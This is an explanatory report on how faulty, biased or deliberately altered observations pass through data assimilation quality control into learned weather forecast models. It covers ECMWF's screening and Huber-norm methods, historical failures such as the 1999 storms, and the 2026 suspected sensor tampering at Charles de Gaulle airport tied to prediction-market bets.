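# Faulty, Spoofed and Manipulated Observations as Inputs to Learned Weather Forecast Models

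## How does an observation become a learned forecast, and where can it go wrong?

Forecasting the weather by computer requires working out the current state of the atmosphere and then calculating how it will change. For the second step, weather services have relied since the 1950s on physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion numerically. Since about 2022, learned models have caught up with them. A learned model is a neural network fitted to decades of past weather, and it contains no equations of motion. Several weather services now run learned models every day alongside their physics-based ones.

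Both kinds start from a description of the present that rests on observations, which are values measured by stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and satellites, each with a time and a place. Instruments break, people install them in bad spots, radio interference corrupts the signals they depend on, and someone with a motive could change a value on purpose. How much a bad value harms a learned forecast depends heavily on where it gets in, and following one ordinary reading shows the places where that can happen.

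### From a thermometer to an analysis

Suppose a thermometer at an airfield reads 14.0 °C at noon. It sits in a ventilated screen about two metres above short grass, so that it measures the temperature of the air rather than of the sunlit ground. Software at the station puts the value in a coded report with the station's identifier and the time, and sends it to the national weather service, which shares it with forecasting centres around the world. One of these centres, the British Met Office, processes more than 50 billion observations a day.

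The reading then goes through quality control, the checks that reject an observation or reduce its weight. Some need little more than the report itself, such as checks that the value is physically possible, that the position matches the one on file for that station, and that the jump since the last report is believable. For the more powerful checks, the centre compares the reading with the background.

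The background, or first guess, is a short forecast started a few hours earlier that serves as the first estimate of the present atmosphere. If it puts the airfield at 12.0 °C, the departure, which is the observation minus the background's value, is +2.0 °C. The thermometer may read high, or the earlier forecast may have missed some warm air, in which case the reading is useful to the centre. One modest departure isn't enough to tell which. A departure of thirty degrees almost certainly means a gross error, which is an error far larger than the instrument's normal noise.

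Data assimilation combines the background with the observations that pass, weighting each by its expected error, to produce the analysis, a gridded estimate of the whole atmosphere. If the centre expects the background and the thermometer to be equally unreliable, the analysis at the airfield is halfway between them, at 13.0 °C. If four neighbouring stations, just as reliable, all agree with the background, there are six equally weighted estimates, one of them two degrees high, and the analysis drops to about 12.3 °C. This simplified example assumes that all five stations sample the same air and that their errors are independent. A real system also spreads each departure over the surrounding grid points, and into other variables such as wind and pressure, according to how background errors are correlated.

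The analysis starts both the public forecast and the short forecast that becomes the next background. An error in one analysis therefore affects the background against which the next batch of observations is judged. A thermometer that reads slightly high every day slowly pulls the background towards its readings, so its departures from the background shrink.

### What the learned model does with the analysis

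Most learned models take over after data assimilation. In *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, Pinnington (2026) divides the forecasting chain at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) into four stages: observations, data assimilation, forecast model, and post-processing with dissemination. ECMWF's learned system, the AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System), replaces only the forecast model.

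A learned forecast model needs a long, consistent record of past weather to learn from, and usually gets it from a reanalysis, which a forecasting centre makes by running one fixed version of its assimilation system over historical observations. The archive of everyday analyses is a poor substitute because the centre changes its software every year or so, which changes the character of the analyses. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, starts in 1940 and gives hourly states of the atmosphere on a grid of about a quarter of a degree, or roughly 30 km.

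*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model is trained. The network receives the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error over ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. A shorter round on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 then trains the network to forecast from its own output, at first for one step and eventually for twelve, or three days. The finished model also uses each prediction as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps, which one graphics processor completes in about two and a half minutes.

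The model receives no new observations after its two starting states, so any errors in those states feed into every later step. The ERA5 states used for training have already been through quality control and assimilation, so they contain almost no raw observation errors. Some faulty readings got into ERA5, but assimilation weakened their effect. This kind of training therefore does not reward a model for handling faulty readings well.

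Software and human forecasters turn the model's output into the local forecasts and warnings that people receive. The learned model is often one of several sources they use. According to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*, physics-based prediction still underpins Britain's national severe weather warnings, and the Met Office treats learned models as a complement to it.

### Three designs of learned system

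Analysis-initialised models, such as the AIFS, start from a conventional analysis. All the learned systems now in daily service at ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) are of this type. ECMWF put version 2 of the AIFS into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It has two forms: AIFS Single, which makes one forecast, and AIFS ENS, which makes an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. On the same day, ECMWF stopped its real-time runs of outside developers' learned models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. ECMWF states that AIFS ENS starts from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based system, regridded to about 31 km, and that no observations were used in training.

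NOAA's counterpart, the AIGFS (Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System), entered service in December 2025. Its developers built it on GraphCast and fine-tuned it with NOAA's own analyses (NOAA, *Change Log*). Version 1.1 followed on 27 July 2026, after further training on four years of those analyses (National Weather Service, *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)*, 2026). NOAA also runs a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts, the AIGEFS, and a hybrid of 62, the HGEFS, which combines those 31 with 31 from its physics-based ensemble (ECO Magazine, *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*).

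End-to-end models produce forecasts from observations without conventional data assimilation. Some, like conventional systems, still combine new observations with a background, which is the system's own previous forecast. In each six-hour cycle of FuXi Weather, a research system from Shanghai, one neural network merges the background with new data, mainly from satellites, and a second network produces the next forecast from the result. In a conventional system, explicit error statistics govern the merging instead.

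Other systems do without a background. The best-known is Aardvark Weather, which Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) describe in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*. It has three networks. An encoder turns raw observations into a gridded starting state, a processor steps that state forward a day at a time, and a decoder makes forecasts for individual stations. Vaughan and colleagues deliberately left out the previous forecast, arguing that a system without this loop is simpler to train and does not degrade as errors build up over time. Without a background value, Aardvark can compare a reading only with other observations, and it takes in about 8% of those available to a conventional system.

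"End-to-end" describes how these systems run more than where their skill comes from. Vaughan and colleagues trained Aardvark's encoder to reproduce ERA5, so conventional assimilation shaped the encoder even though Aardvark uses none when it makes a forecast. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) goes further. Pinnington describes a network that learns from past observations to predict future ones, with no gridded analysis in between. But Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that such efforts still rely on observational products with physical modelling built in.

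### Causes and forms of bad input

It helps to sort bad inputs by both cause and form. A failed ventilation fan and a person with a heat source can both make a thermometer read two degrees high, and an automatic check that receives only the number cannot tell which caused the error. The cause still matters because a person who knows how the checks work, unlike a broken fan, can choose a value that just passes.

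The mildest form of error is random noise, the small scatter in any instrument's readings. Data assimilation accounts for it in the weights given to observations. A steady bias has the same sign in every report, so averaging over time does not remove it, and the loop described above can hide it. Gross errors do the most damage per reading but are the easiest to spot.

Coordinated small changes are harder to detect because each altered value stays inside the normal range of departures and the altered values are consistent with one another. In the airfield example, if all five stations read two degrees high, neighbouring stations agree perfectly and the analysis rises to about 13.7 °C, compared with 12.3 °C when only one station is wrong. A faulty batch of identical sensors could produce such errors without an attacker, as could a calibration error in one satellite instrument that supplies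 thousands of values.

| Cause | Example | Where it enters the chain | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument fault, including faulty coding of the report | Failed fan; wrong position on file | Measurement or transmission | Noise, steady bias or gross error |
| Poor siting | Thermometer beside a wall or tarmac | Measurement | Steady bias, often worse in sun and light wind |
| Radio interference | Jammed satellite navigation on a weather balloon; a transmitter in a band that a weather satellite measures | Measurement, including the position and time attached to it | Missing data or gross error; a bias if the interference is weak |
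| Deliberate alteration of observations | Heated sensor; forged reports | Measurement or transmission | Any, including coordinated small changes |
| Deliberate alteration of the analysis | Edited grid file | Between data assimilation and the forecast model | Any, including a pattern computed to mislead the model |

People jam or imitate satellite-navigation signals deliberately, but their targets are usually aircraft, drones or ships, and the damage to weather data is a side effect.

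The last row differs from the others because the change is to the gridded state that the centre has computed from the observations, so the instruments may all be working and every report may be genuine. Any change to that state, random or deliberate, is an initial-condition perturbation.

### Why the point of entry matters

Two upgrades of ECMWF's physics-based system changed the fields from which the AIFS starts, and showed how directly a learned model responds to its analysis even without a bad observation or an attacker. In 2025 the first operational version of the AIFS forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Pinnington traces them to a shift in the initial soil moisture, which came with a new version of the physics-based system, and to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain that the AIFS had learned in training. ECMWF found that the false rain kept returning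 to the same places, including parts of the English Fens and southern Mongolia. It was commonly a millimetre or two a day but could reach 25 mm. The remedy included retraining the model with the weight on soil moisture cut by a factor of 100.

The other case was the May 2026 upgrade, which ECMWF regarded as an improvement to the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that the old AIFS's errors in two-metre temperature were up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis. ECMWF caught this in testing and trained version 2 partly on five months of prototype data. That removed most of the harm, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, still found weaknesses over Arctic sea ice.

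Both upgrades altered whole fields, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a single wrong number. They do show that nothing between the analysis and the model detected or reduced the change. An observation, by contrast, has to pass quality control and is then weighed against the background and neighbouring observations. In the toy calculation, a reading two degrees too high raised the analysis by a third of a degree. If the same two-degree error were written directly into the analysis, the model would start from the full error.

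The dilution is uneven. A lone buoy in an empty stretch of ocean, where the background is uncertain, moves the analysis far more than one airfield among many. A change made directly to the analysis is not diluted, but the forecast model may damp it or amplify it. An intruder who wants to put a chosen pattern into the model's starting state through observations must alter many of them so that they agree with one another and are plausible given the background, whereas one with write access to the analysis needs to change only one file.

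## How does data assimilation catch bad observations, and what gets past it?

The *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes ECMWF's quality control procedure in detail, including the rejection limits. It covers the version of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based system, that entered service in May 2026. Most of the current figures below come from it.

### Screening the reports

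The software first runs checks that need only the report. It tests whether the format is right, whether the position, date and time make sense and, for satellite data, whether the values lie within climatological limits, the range that past records make plausible. It compares a weather station's stated position with the register kept by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. If the two differ by more than 0.1 degrees of latitude or longitude, or by more than 5 metres in height, the software uses the register's values, which ECMWF has found to be right more often than the station's. Height matters because air pressure near sea level falls by about 1 hPa for every 8 metres of ascent, so a station with the wrong height on file gives a wrong pressure in every report, even if its barometer is accurate.

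The blocklist comes next. It is a file of rules for leaving data out, however plausible a reading looks. Some rules are standing policy, such as ECMWF's exclusion of failed satellite instruments and of stations that lie too far below the ground surface in its model. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, show why the second rule exists. They traced a cluster of pressure readings five to ten standard deviations above the background to stations in alpine valleys, which the model's smoothed terrain fills in. The barometers were working properly, but the model had no air at that height to compare their readings with.

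Another part of the blocklist changes from month to month. ECMWF staff compare each station's observations with the background and add stations that have recently been too noisy or too biased. This is the main defence against an instrument that is always wrong, but it works only after the station has made many readings.

Then the software runs the background check. If the errors of the background and the observation are independent, the departure between them should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$, where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the expected errors of the background and the observation. The software divides each departure by this figure. For temperature, wind and humidity, it labels a result above 3 "probably correct", above 4 "probably incorrect" and above 5 "incorrect". For surface pressure the thresholds are 3.5, 5 and 6. The software normally rejects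 only "incorrect" readings, but it also rejects "probably incorrect" ones from heights between the standard levels of a balloon report. Some sources have additional rules. For example, the software rejects an aircraft report of no wind if the background wind is above 5 metres per second.

ECMWF estimates the expected background error from the spread of an ensemble of assimilations, so the limits widen where the forecast is uncertain. This makes the check more likely to accept a correct reading in a developing storm, but also a wrong reading in a poorly observed region.

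Since May 2026, ECMWF has also repeated the screening several times during each analysis, comparing readings with the latest estimate of the atmosphere instead of only the original background. A reading that fails at first can be accepted later if other observations have moved the estimate closer to it.

The software compares reports with one another only after the background check. It removes duplicates, including copies that arrive under a slightly different station identifier, and drops a stretch of a balloon's profile if four consecutive layers look suspicious. It then thins the data by dividing the surface into boxes about 17 km wide and keeping one preferred report from each. For aircraft, the boxes are 44 km wide near the ground and 95 km wide near cruising height.

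Thinning reduces the volume of data and keeps clusters of reports from having too much influence on the analysis, but it can remove the neighbours that would have contradicted a bad reading. If the five stations in the earlier airfield example were in one box, only one station's report would reach the analysis. ECMWF ranks surface reports by type, by how closely the station's height matches the model's terrain, and by whether they include a usable pressure value, but not by the accuracy of the thermometer.

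Some centres run a separate buddy check, which predicts each reading from those around it and rejects the reading if it differs too much from the prediction. This is most useful for dense networks of uneven quality, such as private weather stations. ECMWF's published quality-control sequence has no separate buddy check, so neighbouring stations affect how a reading is treated mainly within the analysis.

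### How far one reading moves the analysis

The readings that survive enter the analysis formula:

$$x_a = x_b + K(y - Hx_b)$$

Here $x_b$ is the background, a list of every value on the model's grid, $x_a$ is the analysis, and $y$ is the list of observations. $H$ converts the model's values into what the instruments should have measured. For a thermometer it interpolates between grid points, and for a satellite it calculates the radiation that the model's atmosphere would send upwards. The bracket therefore contains the departures, and the matrix $K$ sets how much each departure changes each grid value:

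$$K = BH^T(HBH^T + R)^{-1}$$

$B$ holds the expected background errors and their correlations from place to place, and $R$ holds the same for the observations. These matrices are far too large for ECMWF to calculate $K$ directly, so it uses 4D-Var, which searches for the atmospheric state with the smallest total penalty. The penalty adds up the squared distances from the background and from all observations in a window of several hours, each divided by its expected error variance. If $H$ is linear, the search and the formula give the same answer.

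For one reading of one temperature, $K$ reduces to a single number:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

Holm (2014), in the ECMWF training lecture *Variational Quality Control*, points out that this weight does not depend on the observed value. The formula moves the analysis by the same fraction of the departure whether the reading is 1 K or 50 K from the background, so a centre can't rely on the formula alone.

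Suppose the background and a thermometer both have expected errors of 1 K, the background happens to be exactly right, and the thermometer reads 5 K too warm. The reading gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so if ECMWF accepts it in full, the analysis becomes 2.5 K too warm at the station. The error also spreads, warming the analysis by 1.5 K at a grid point whose background error has a correlation of 0.6 with the background error at the station.

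The expected standard deviation of the departure is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4 K, so the 5 K reading lies 3.5 standard deviations out. A centre that rejects readings beyond 3 standard deviations would reject it. Under ECMWF's standard limits it counts as "probably correct" and stays in, as would a reading with any error up to about 7 K.

### Reducing the weight instead of rejecting

Under a fixed limit, a reading just inside it counts as sound and one just outside it as worthless. In the late 1980s Lorenc and Hammon replaced this with an estimate of the probability of a gross error, given the departure.

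Suppose that one reading in a hundred has a gross error, and that a gross error is equally likely to put the reading anywhere within 10 K of the background. For a reading 5 K from the background, the probability density for a gross error is then 0.01 × 1/20, or 0.00050 per kelvin. For a sound instrument, the normal distribution gives 0.99 × 0.00054, or about 0.00054 per kelvin. Dividing the first density by the sum of the two gives a 48% chance of a gross error.

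If a neighbouring thermometer measuring the same air also reads 5 K above the background, the chance that the first one has a gross error falls to about 2%, assuming gross errors occur independently in the two instruments. A wrong background is far more likely than two instruments failing in the same way. A buddy check uses this reasoning, which depends on the errors being independent.

According to Tavolato and Isaksen, Ingleby and Lorenc argued in 1993 for the description of observation errors used here, a normal distribution plus a small flat one for gross errors. Andersson and Järvinen (1999), in *Variational quality control*, describe how ECMWF built it into the 4D-Var search itself. A version of this scheme ran there from 1996 to 2009. The weight of a reading is one minus its probability of gross error:

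$$W = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + e^{-z^2/2}}$$

Here $z$ is the distance between the reading and the current estimate of the atmosphere, in units of observation error, and $\gamma$ depends on how common gross errors are and how widely they scatter. Under the earlier assumptions, $\gamma$ is about 0.0013. The 5 K reading has a $z$ of 5 when measured from the background, which gives it a weight of 0.3%, close to rejection.

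However, if other observations pull the estimate 2.5 K towards the reading, $z$ falls to 2.5 and the weight recovers to 97%. Agreement among stations can therefore restore the influence of a correct but surprising reading, unless the background check has already removed it.

Tavolato and Isaksen tested the assumption behind the flat distribution using 18 months of ECMWF departures, from February 2006 to September 2007, for a wide range of observation types. If most outliers were gross errors unrelated to the weather, the count of departures should level off at large values. For nearly all types it kept falling, roughly exponentially, after they excluded stations that were always wrong. They concluded that most outliers carry some information. Their explanation is that automatic stations rarely produce the one-off errors that people make, such as swapped digits, and tend to be either reliable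 or always wrong.

A departure combines the errors of the observation and the background, so the distribution of departures can't show on its own which of the two produced an outlier.

In September 2009, ECMWF replaced the flat distribution with the Huber norm. The penalty for disagreeing with an observation now grows with the square of the distance from it up to a transition point, and linearly beyond that. If $z$ is the distance in units of observation error and $c$ is the transition point, the penalty is $z^2$ when $|z| \le c$ and $2c|z| - c^2$ when $|z| > c$. ECMWF fits the transition points separately for each type of observation. For temperatures measured by balloons in the stratosphere, the transition point on the warm side is 1.5.

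Tavolato and Isaksen define the weight as the Huber penalty divided by the ordinary squared penalty. For the 5 K reading that is 12.75/25, or 51%. The effect on the analysis depends on the slope of the penalty, which stops increasing beyond the transition point. The background's pull grows as the analysis moves away from it, and the analysis settles where that pull equals the constant pull of the observation, which is at 1.5 K in the example. A reading 8 K too warm would also move the analysis by 1.5 K.

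The Huber norm limits the harm a lone outlier can do, so ECMWF could relax the background check from about 5 standard deviations to about 15 for the data types that use the norm. For stratospheric balloon temperatures, the approximate limit went from 5.2 K to 29 K. Tavolato and Isaksen suggest that the check then serves only to stop absurd values, such as a temperature of zero kelvin. The limits of 3, 4 and 5 in the 2026 documentation are general defaults, which ECMWF can change in its settings.

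ECMWF applies a separate rule to two-metre temperatures, such as those from the airfield. When the departure $d$ exceeds its expected size, ECMWF multiplies the observation's assumed error by $d/\sqrt{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_b^2}$. It introduced the rule because some of these readings had been changing the analysis too much, especially in high-latitude winters. For the 5 K departure, the assumed error rises from 1 K to 3.5 K, and the analysis moves by only 0.4 K.

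The table applies each treatment separately to the same example: one thermometer, expected errors of 1 K and a background that is exactly right.

| Treatment | Analysis error if the reading is 2 K too warm | 5 K too warm | 8 K too warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept in full | 1.0 K | 2.5 K | 4.0 K |
| Reject beyond 3 standard deviations | 1.0 K | 0 | 0 |
| Reject beyond 5 standard deviations | 1.0 K | 2.5 K | 0 |
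| Normal plus flat distribution, weight measured from the background | 1.0 K | 0.01 K | 0 |
| Huber norm, transition point 1.5 | 1.0 K | 1.5 K | 1.5 K |
| ECMWF's rule for two-metre temperature | 0.7 K | 0.4 K | 0.2 K |

The methods differ widely at 5 K and 8 K but hardly at all at 2 K. In this example, under ECMWF's two-metre rule, a wrong reading shifts the analysis most, by 0.7 K, when its departure is about 1.4 K, which is small enough to look ordinary.

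### Correct readings rejected in storms

Strict limits can also reject good observations, a problem that is worst when the background is badly wrong. In the last week of December 1999, two small, violent storms, Lothar and Martin, crossed France and Germany. At that time ECMWF typically rejected a pressure reading that differed from the background by more than about 4 hPa. Near the centre of a fast-deepening storm, the background, which is a short forecast, can easily be wrong by more than that.

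The storm Martin reached the French coast on 27 December. ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that preceded ERA5, both made it too weak and put it in the wrong place. In ERA-Interim, the background check had rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. Tavolato and Isaksen (2010), in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS*, report that an analysis by hand found all the French readings correct. When they reran the case with the new method, every station received a weight of at least 16%, the storm's centre moved west to where the observations had it, and its central pressure fell significantly.

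The checks are harder to blame for the error in Lothar, a day earlier. ERA-Interim again rejected the lowest readings, but it placed the storm correctly. Its lowest analysed pressure was 978.0 hPa, against an observed 962.4 hPa. Using the Huber norm at the same resolution lowered the analysed pressure by only 1.1 hPa, to 976.9 hPa, and a finer grid brought it to 974.3 hPa. Most of the gap remained after the readings were accepted, partly because the grid was too coarse to represent so small a storm.

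Rejecting observations can also worsen forecasts far away. In early June 2008, several centres' five-day forecasts for Europe were exceptionally poor. Tavolato and Isaksen linked ECMWF's failure to balloon and aircraft readings from about 12 km above North America, most of which had been rejected for falling just outside the limits. When they repeated the forecast with the Huber norm, the system used all these readings, and the forecast of the westerly flow over Europe improved greatly.

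They chose these events because they expected the new method to make the biggest difference there, so the cases don't measure its average value. Over three ordinary months in 2008, it brought a small improvement in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics and no change in the southern.

ECMWF also uses the background to correct some errors automatically. Boeing 787 aircraft can report a southerly wind as a northerly one, so ECMWF reverses the north-south component of an aircraft's wind report if the reversed value fits the background much better. The software does not check the aircraft type because the records of type are patchy. If the background has a wind shift in the wrong place, this rule could reverse a correct report.

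### How much data the checks remove

About one tenth of all observed data remains after ECMWF's screening. For satellite radiances, which are measurements of radiation, 10–20% of reports remain, and for conventional observations such as those from stations, balloons and aircraft, about 40% do. These figures are a poor guide to how many readings are faulty, because data is also removed for thinning, duplication, cloud in the satellite's view and standing policy, and the documentation does not give a breakdown.

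Older figures from Tavolato and Isaksen do separate out the suspicious readings. They compare how the old and new rules treated the same conventional data from 15 November to 31 December 2008. "Low weight" means a weight below 25%.

| Observation | Rejected by background check, old → Huber | Low weight, old → Huber |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, land stations | 0.58% → 0.19% | 0.11% → 0.42% |
| Wind, drifting buoys | 4.05% → 0.77% | 1.56% → 6.63% |
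| Temperature, balloons near the ground | 0.88% → 0.03% | 1.45% → 4.33% |
| Temperature, aircraft at higher levels | 0.08% → 0.00% | 0.05% → 0.19% |

The combined share is around 1% or less for most types, but well above that for buoys and the lowest part of balloon flights. The new rules mainly moved readings from rejection to low weight. They also raised the total for buoy winds and low-level balloon temperatures, because ECMWF had reduced the assumed observation errors at the same time. These percentages count readings that looked suspicious, so they include some correct readings and leave out faulty ones that looked normal.

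### Correcting a steady bias

A steady bias calls for a different remedy, since a station that always reads 2 hPa too high still gives useful information about rises and falls. In *Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors*, Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier (1999) treated a station's run of pressure readings as a unit, so that quality control kept or rejected all of them together. They also gave the run's average less weight relative to its changes over time.

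ECMWF dropped that method after it began correcting each station's pressure bias directly in 2005. The current scheme calculates a robust average of each station's departures over the past 14 days and subtracts it from new readings. It does this only if there are more than 20 readings, their scatter is below 1.5 hPa, and the bias is large enough. The minimum bias is 0.9 hPa for buoys. For other surface stations it is 1.2 hPa up to 40 degrees of latitude, rising to 1.7 hPa at the poles, because the model's own local biases can be larger there. A land station that is always off by 1 hPa therefore stays uncorrected.

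Satellite instruments need something more flexible, because their biases vary with the viewing angle and the state of the atmosphere. Variational bias correction, which Dee described in the mid-2000s, estimates the bias during the 4D-Var search. The observation's part of the penalty no longer measures $y - H(x)$. It measures

$$y - H(x) - \sum_i \beta_i p_i(x)$$

where the $p_i$ are known quantities such as viewing angle or the temperature of a layer of air, and the $\beta_i$ are coefficients that the search adjusts along with the weather. A further penalty discourages the coefficients from straying far from their previous values. If an instrument's readings disagree steadily with the background and with other observations, the cheapest solution is to change the coefficients and leave the weather alone.

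ECMWF uses the same system to introduce new satellites. It can let a new satellite's data update the bias coefficients without changing the temperature or humidity of the analysis.

Bias correction cannot reliably distinguish instrument errors from model errors. If the model is steadily too cold in some layer and few other instruments measure it, the correction will attribute the model's error to a sound satellite. If an instrument drifts slowly, the coefficients adjust to offset the drift. That usually protects the analysis, but it also keeps the corrected departures small, so a check on those departures will not reveal the drift. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the observations that anchor it. For weather balloon temperatures and humidities, ECMWF uses night-time readings from two radiosonde models made by the Finnish company Vaisala as its reference, so an error in those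 readings would pass to the other radiosonde types.

### What gets past

Small errors pass because they can't be told apart from normal scatter. In the example with expected errors of 1 K, ECMWF's standard background check passes everything up to 7 K. The check is even looser for some instruments, such as infrared sounders, which are satellite instruments that measure radiation in thousands of narrow bands. For these, ECMWF assumes a background error of 3 K, which it describes as a severe overestimate for most of the spectrum. One small error does little harm, as the 2 K column of the table shows, so the danger comes from errors that repeat or agree with one another.

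The Bayesian argument can fail when neighbouring sensors share an error. Two thermometers that fail in the same way look the same as two sound thermometers and a wrong background. The Huber norm makes this worse in one respect, because ECMWF chose it so that outliers that agree with each other could outweigh the background. Suppose five stations all read 8 K too warm, with the same assumed 1 K errors as before. The standard 5-standard-deviation limit would reject all five. With the relaxed limit and the Huber norm, one station moves the analysis by 1.5 K, two by 3 K and all five by 6.7 K. The analysis would move by the same amounts if the stations were right and the background had missed a heat burst.

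Between March and May 2007, Chinese aircraft shared a fault that put a minus sign on reported temperatures above 0 °C. A true 15 °C was reported as −15 °C, an error of 30 K that any background check would catch, but a true 1 °C was reported as −1 °C, an error of 2 K that would normally pass. Tavolato and Isaksen found the fault because the large errors formed an obvious tail in the statistics for the whole fleet.

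ECMWF runs a collective check of this kind on some scatterometers, satellite radars that infer wind from the roughness of the sea. It averages the misfit of the measurements over half-hour slots and treats the whole slot as suspect if the average is more than 1.5 times its usual value. The effects of real weather should average out over so many measurements, so a high average suggests an instrument fault. The check detects only faults that disturb the internal consistency of the measurements.

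Errors in sparsely observed regions are harder to catch, because the background there is uncertain and there are few nearby observations to check them against. If the expected background error is 3 K, the earlier thermometer that reads 5 K too warm departs from the background by only 1.6 standard deviations, so it passes any reasonable limit. The weight of the reading rises from one half to 0.9, and the analysis moves by 4.5 K. The Huber norm makes no difference here, because the analysis ends up only 0.5 K from the reading, well inside the transition point.

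When ECMWF tested the Huber norm on data from December 1999, a steady bias, a sparsely observed region and a relaxed limit combined to let some bad readings through. A remote Antarctic station reported pressure every hour with an almost constant bias of 18 hPa, probably because its height on file was wrong. Near sea level, that bias corresponds to a height error of about 150 metres. Until 26 December the background check rejected almost all the station's readings. That day the differences between the readings and the background forecast shrank slightly, and a few readings passed.

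Each reading had little weight, but the assimilation treated them as independent evidence, and they all shifted the analysis in the same direction. The next background started from that analysis, so it was closer to the station's readings and more of them passed. After four more analyses, the background had moved about 8 hPa towards the station. The bias correction used at the time handled only biases of up to 15 hPa, so it had not been applied to the station until then. The remaining difference was now within that range, and the correction adjusted the readings by 9 hPa. The other 9 hPa stayed in the analysis as a false low-pressure area, which persisted because the corrected readings now matched the background.

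ECMWF solved this by extending the range of the correction to 25 hPa. The scheme then removed 17 hPa, and the false low did not form. The departures had looked normal once the correction settled, and Tavolato and Isaksen write that they noticed the problem only because they had a control analysis to compare with.

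## What goes wrong with weather stations on the ground, and how is it noticed?

The Antarctic station of 1999 was wrong by nearly the same amount every hour. In April 2026, a thermometer at Paris's largest airport instead recorded two false spikes that lasted only minutes. People outside the weather service noticed both spikes, partly because money depended on the readings.

### The spikes at Charles de Gaulle

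On Polymarket, an online prediction market, traders buy shares in the possible outcomes of an event, and each share in the right outcome pays one dollar. One of its daily contracts was on the highest temperature in Paris, as measured at Charles de Gaulle airport by a station of Météo-France, the national weather service. A single reading can set a daily maximum, so a few minutes of extra heat can change who gets paid.

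On the evening of 6 April the thermometer rose by about 4 °C in 12 minutes and then fell back. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) gives a peak of 22.5 °C, while Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* gives 22 °C at around 7 p.m. Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) puts the rise at about 6.30 p.m. One trader won $14,000 or $16,500, depending on the account.

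The second spike is better documented. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* cites the station's data for 15 April. The temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

One trader had bet $119 that 18 °C would not be that day's maximum and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A share cost about half a cent, which implied a roughly one in 180 chance of any other maximum. That price was reasonable because the air was already cooling that evening. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's usual stake.

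Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both spikes to Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was watching the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the airport's readings cross a set value. Traders who doubted the results also raised the matter on a weather forum.

The physical evidence points to a local source of heat. Warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, because warm air can hold more water vapour. Warming from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C would lower relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. A mass of warm, dry air could have the same effect, but it would almost certainly have affected at least one neighbouring station, and Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

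Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but it has not said publicly what those findings were.

The hairdryer in most retellings began as a guess on internet forums, though Hallali and another meteorologist, Paul Marquis, did think that someone had probably held a heating device near the sensor. This would not have been difficult, since Clubic describes a station beside a public road, behind a fence one metre high, with no camera pointed at it.

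Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry on 4 May and assigned it to the national anti-cybercrime office. Boursorama's *La France bloque l'accès depuis son territoire au site de paris* (2026) reports that in July the French gambling regulator still said only that weather probes might have been hacked. No published finding identifies a device or a culprit.

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the readings from Le Bourget, another airport about 9 km away, so the contracts still depend on one thermometer. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket did not announce the change or reverse the payouts.

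### Did the spikes affect a forecast?

News coverage of the case describes false readings and disputed bets, but no forecast that went wrong. A false high reading can set the daily maximum in a climate record, but a forecast centre's analysis gives the same reading only limited weight, and only if it arrives in a report. Airports usually issue routine reports every half hour or every hour, so a spike of a few minutes can fall between two of them.

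If a report did go out at the top of the second spike, and the background had the true temperature of 16.9 °C, the case would match the earlier example of a thermometer that reads 5 K too warm. ECMWF's background check would accept the reading, but its rule for two-metre temperatures would limit the change in the analysis to about 0.4 K. Normal readings from nearby stations would make the change smaller still. It is hard to imagine this affecting the next day's forecast.

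Forecasts for the next hour or two are more vulnerable to false station readings, because some systems adjust them directly to the latest readings. Hallali pointed out that pilots and controllers also use the raw readings for take-offs, landings and choosing a runway, so a false reading could be dangerous even if every forecast is correct.

### What goes wrong with private stations

Charles de Gaulle airport has a professional station, with others of similar quality nearby. Most of the thermometers in a modern city belong to householders, who buy a station from a company such as Netatmo, put it on a balcony or in a garden, and share its readings over the internet. Nobody inspects these stations, but they can outnumber official ones many times over, and they stand in streets and valleys where weather services have no instruments.

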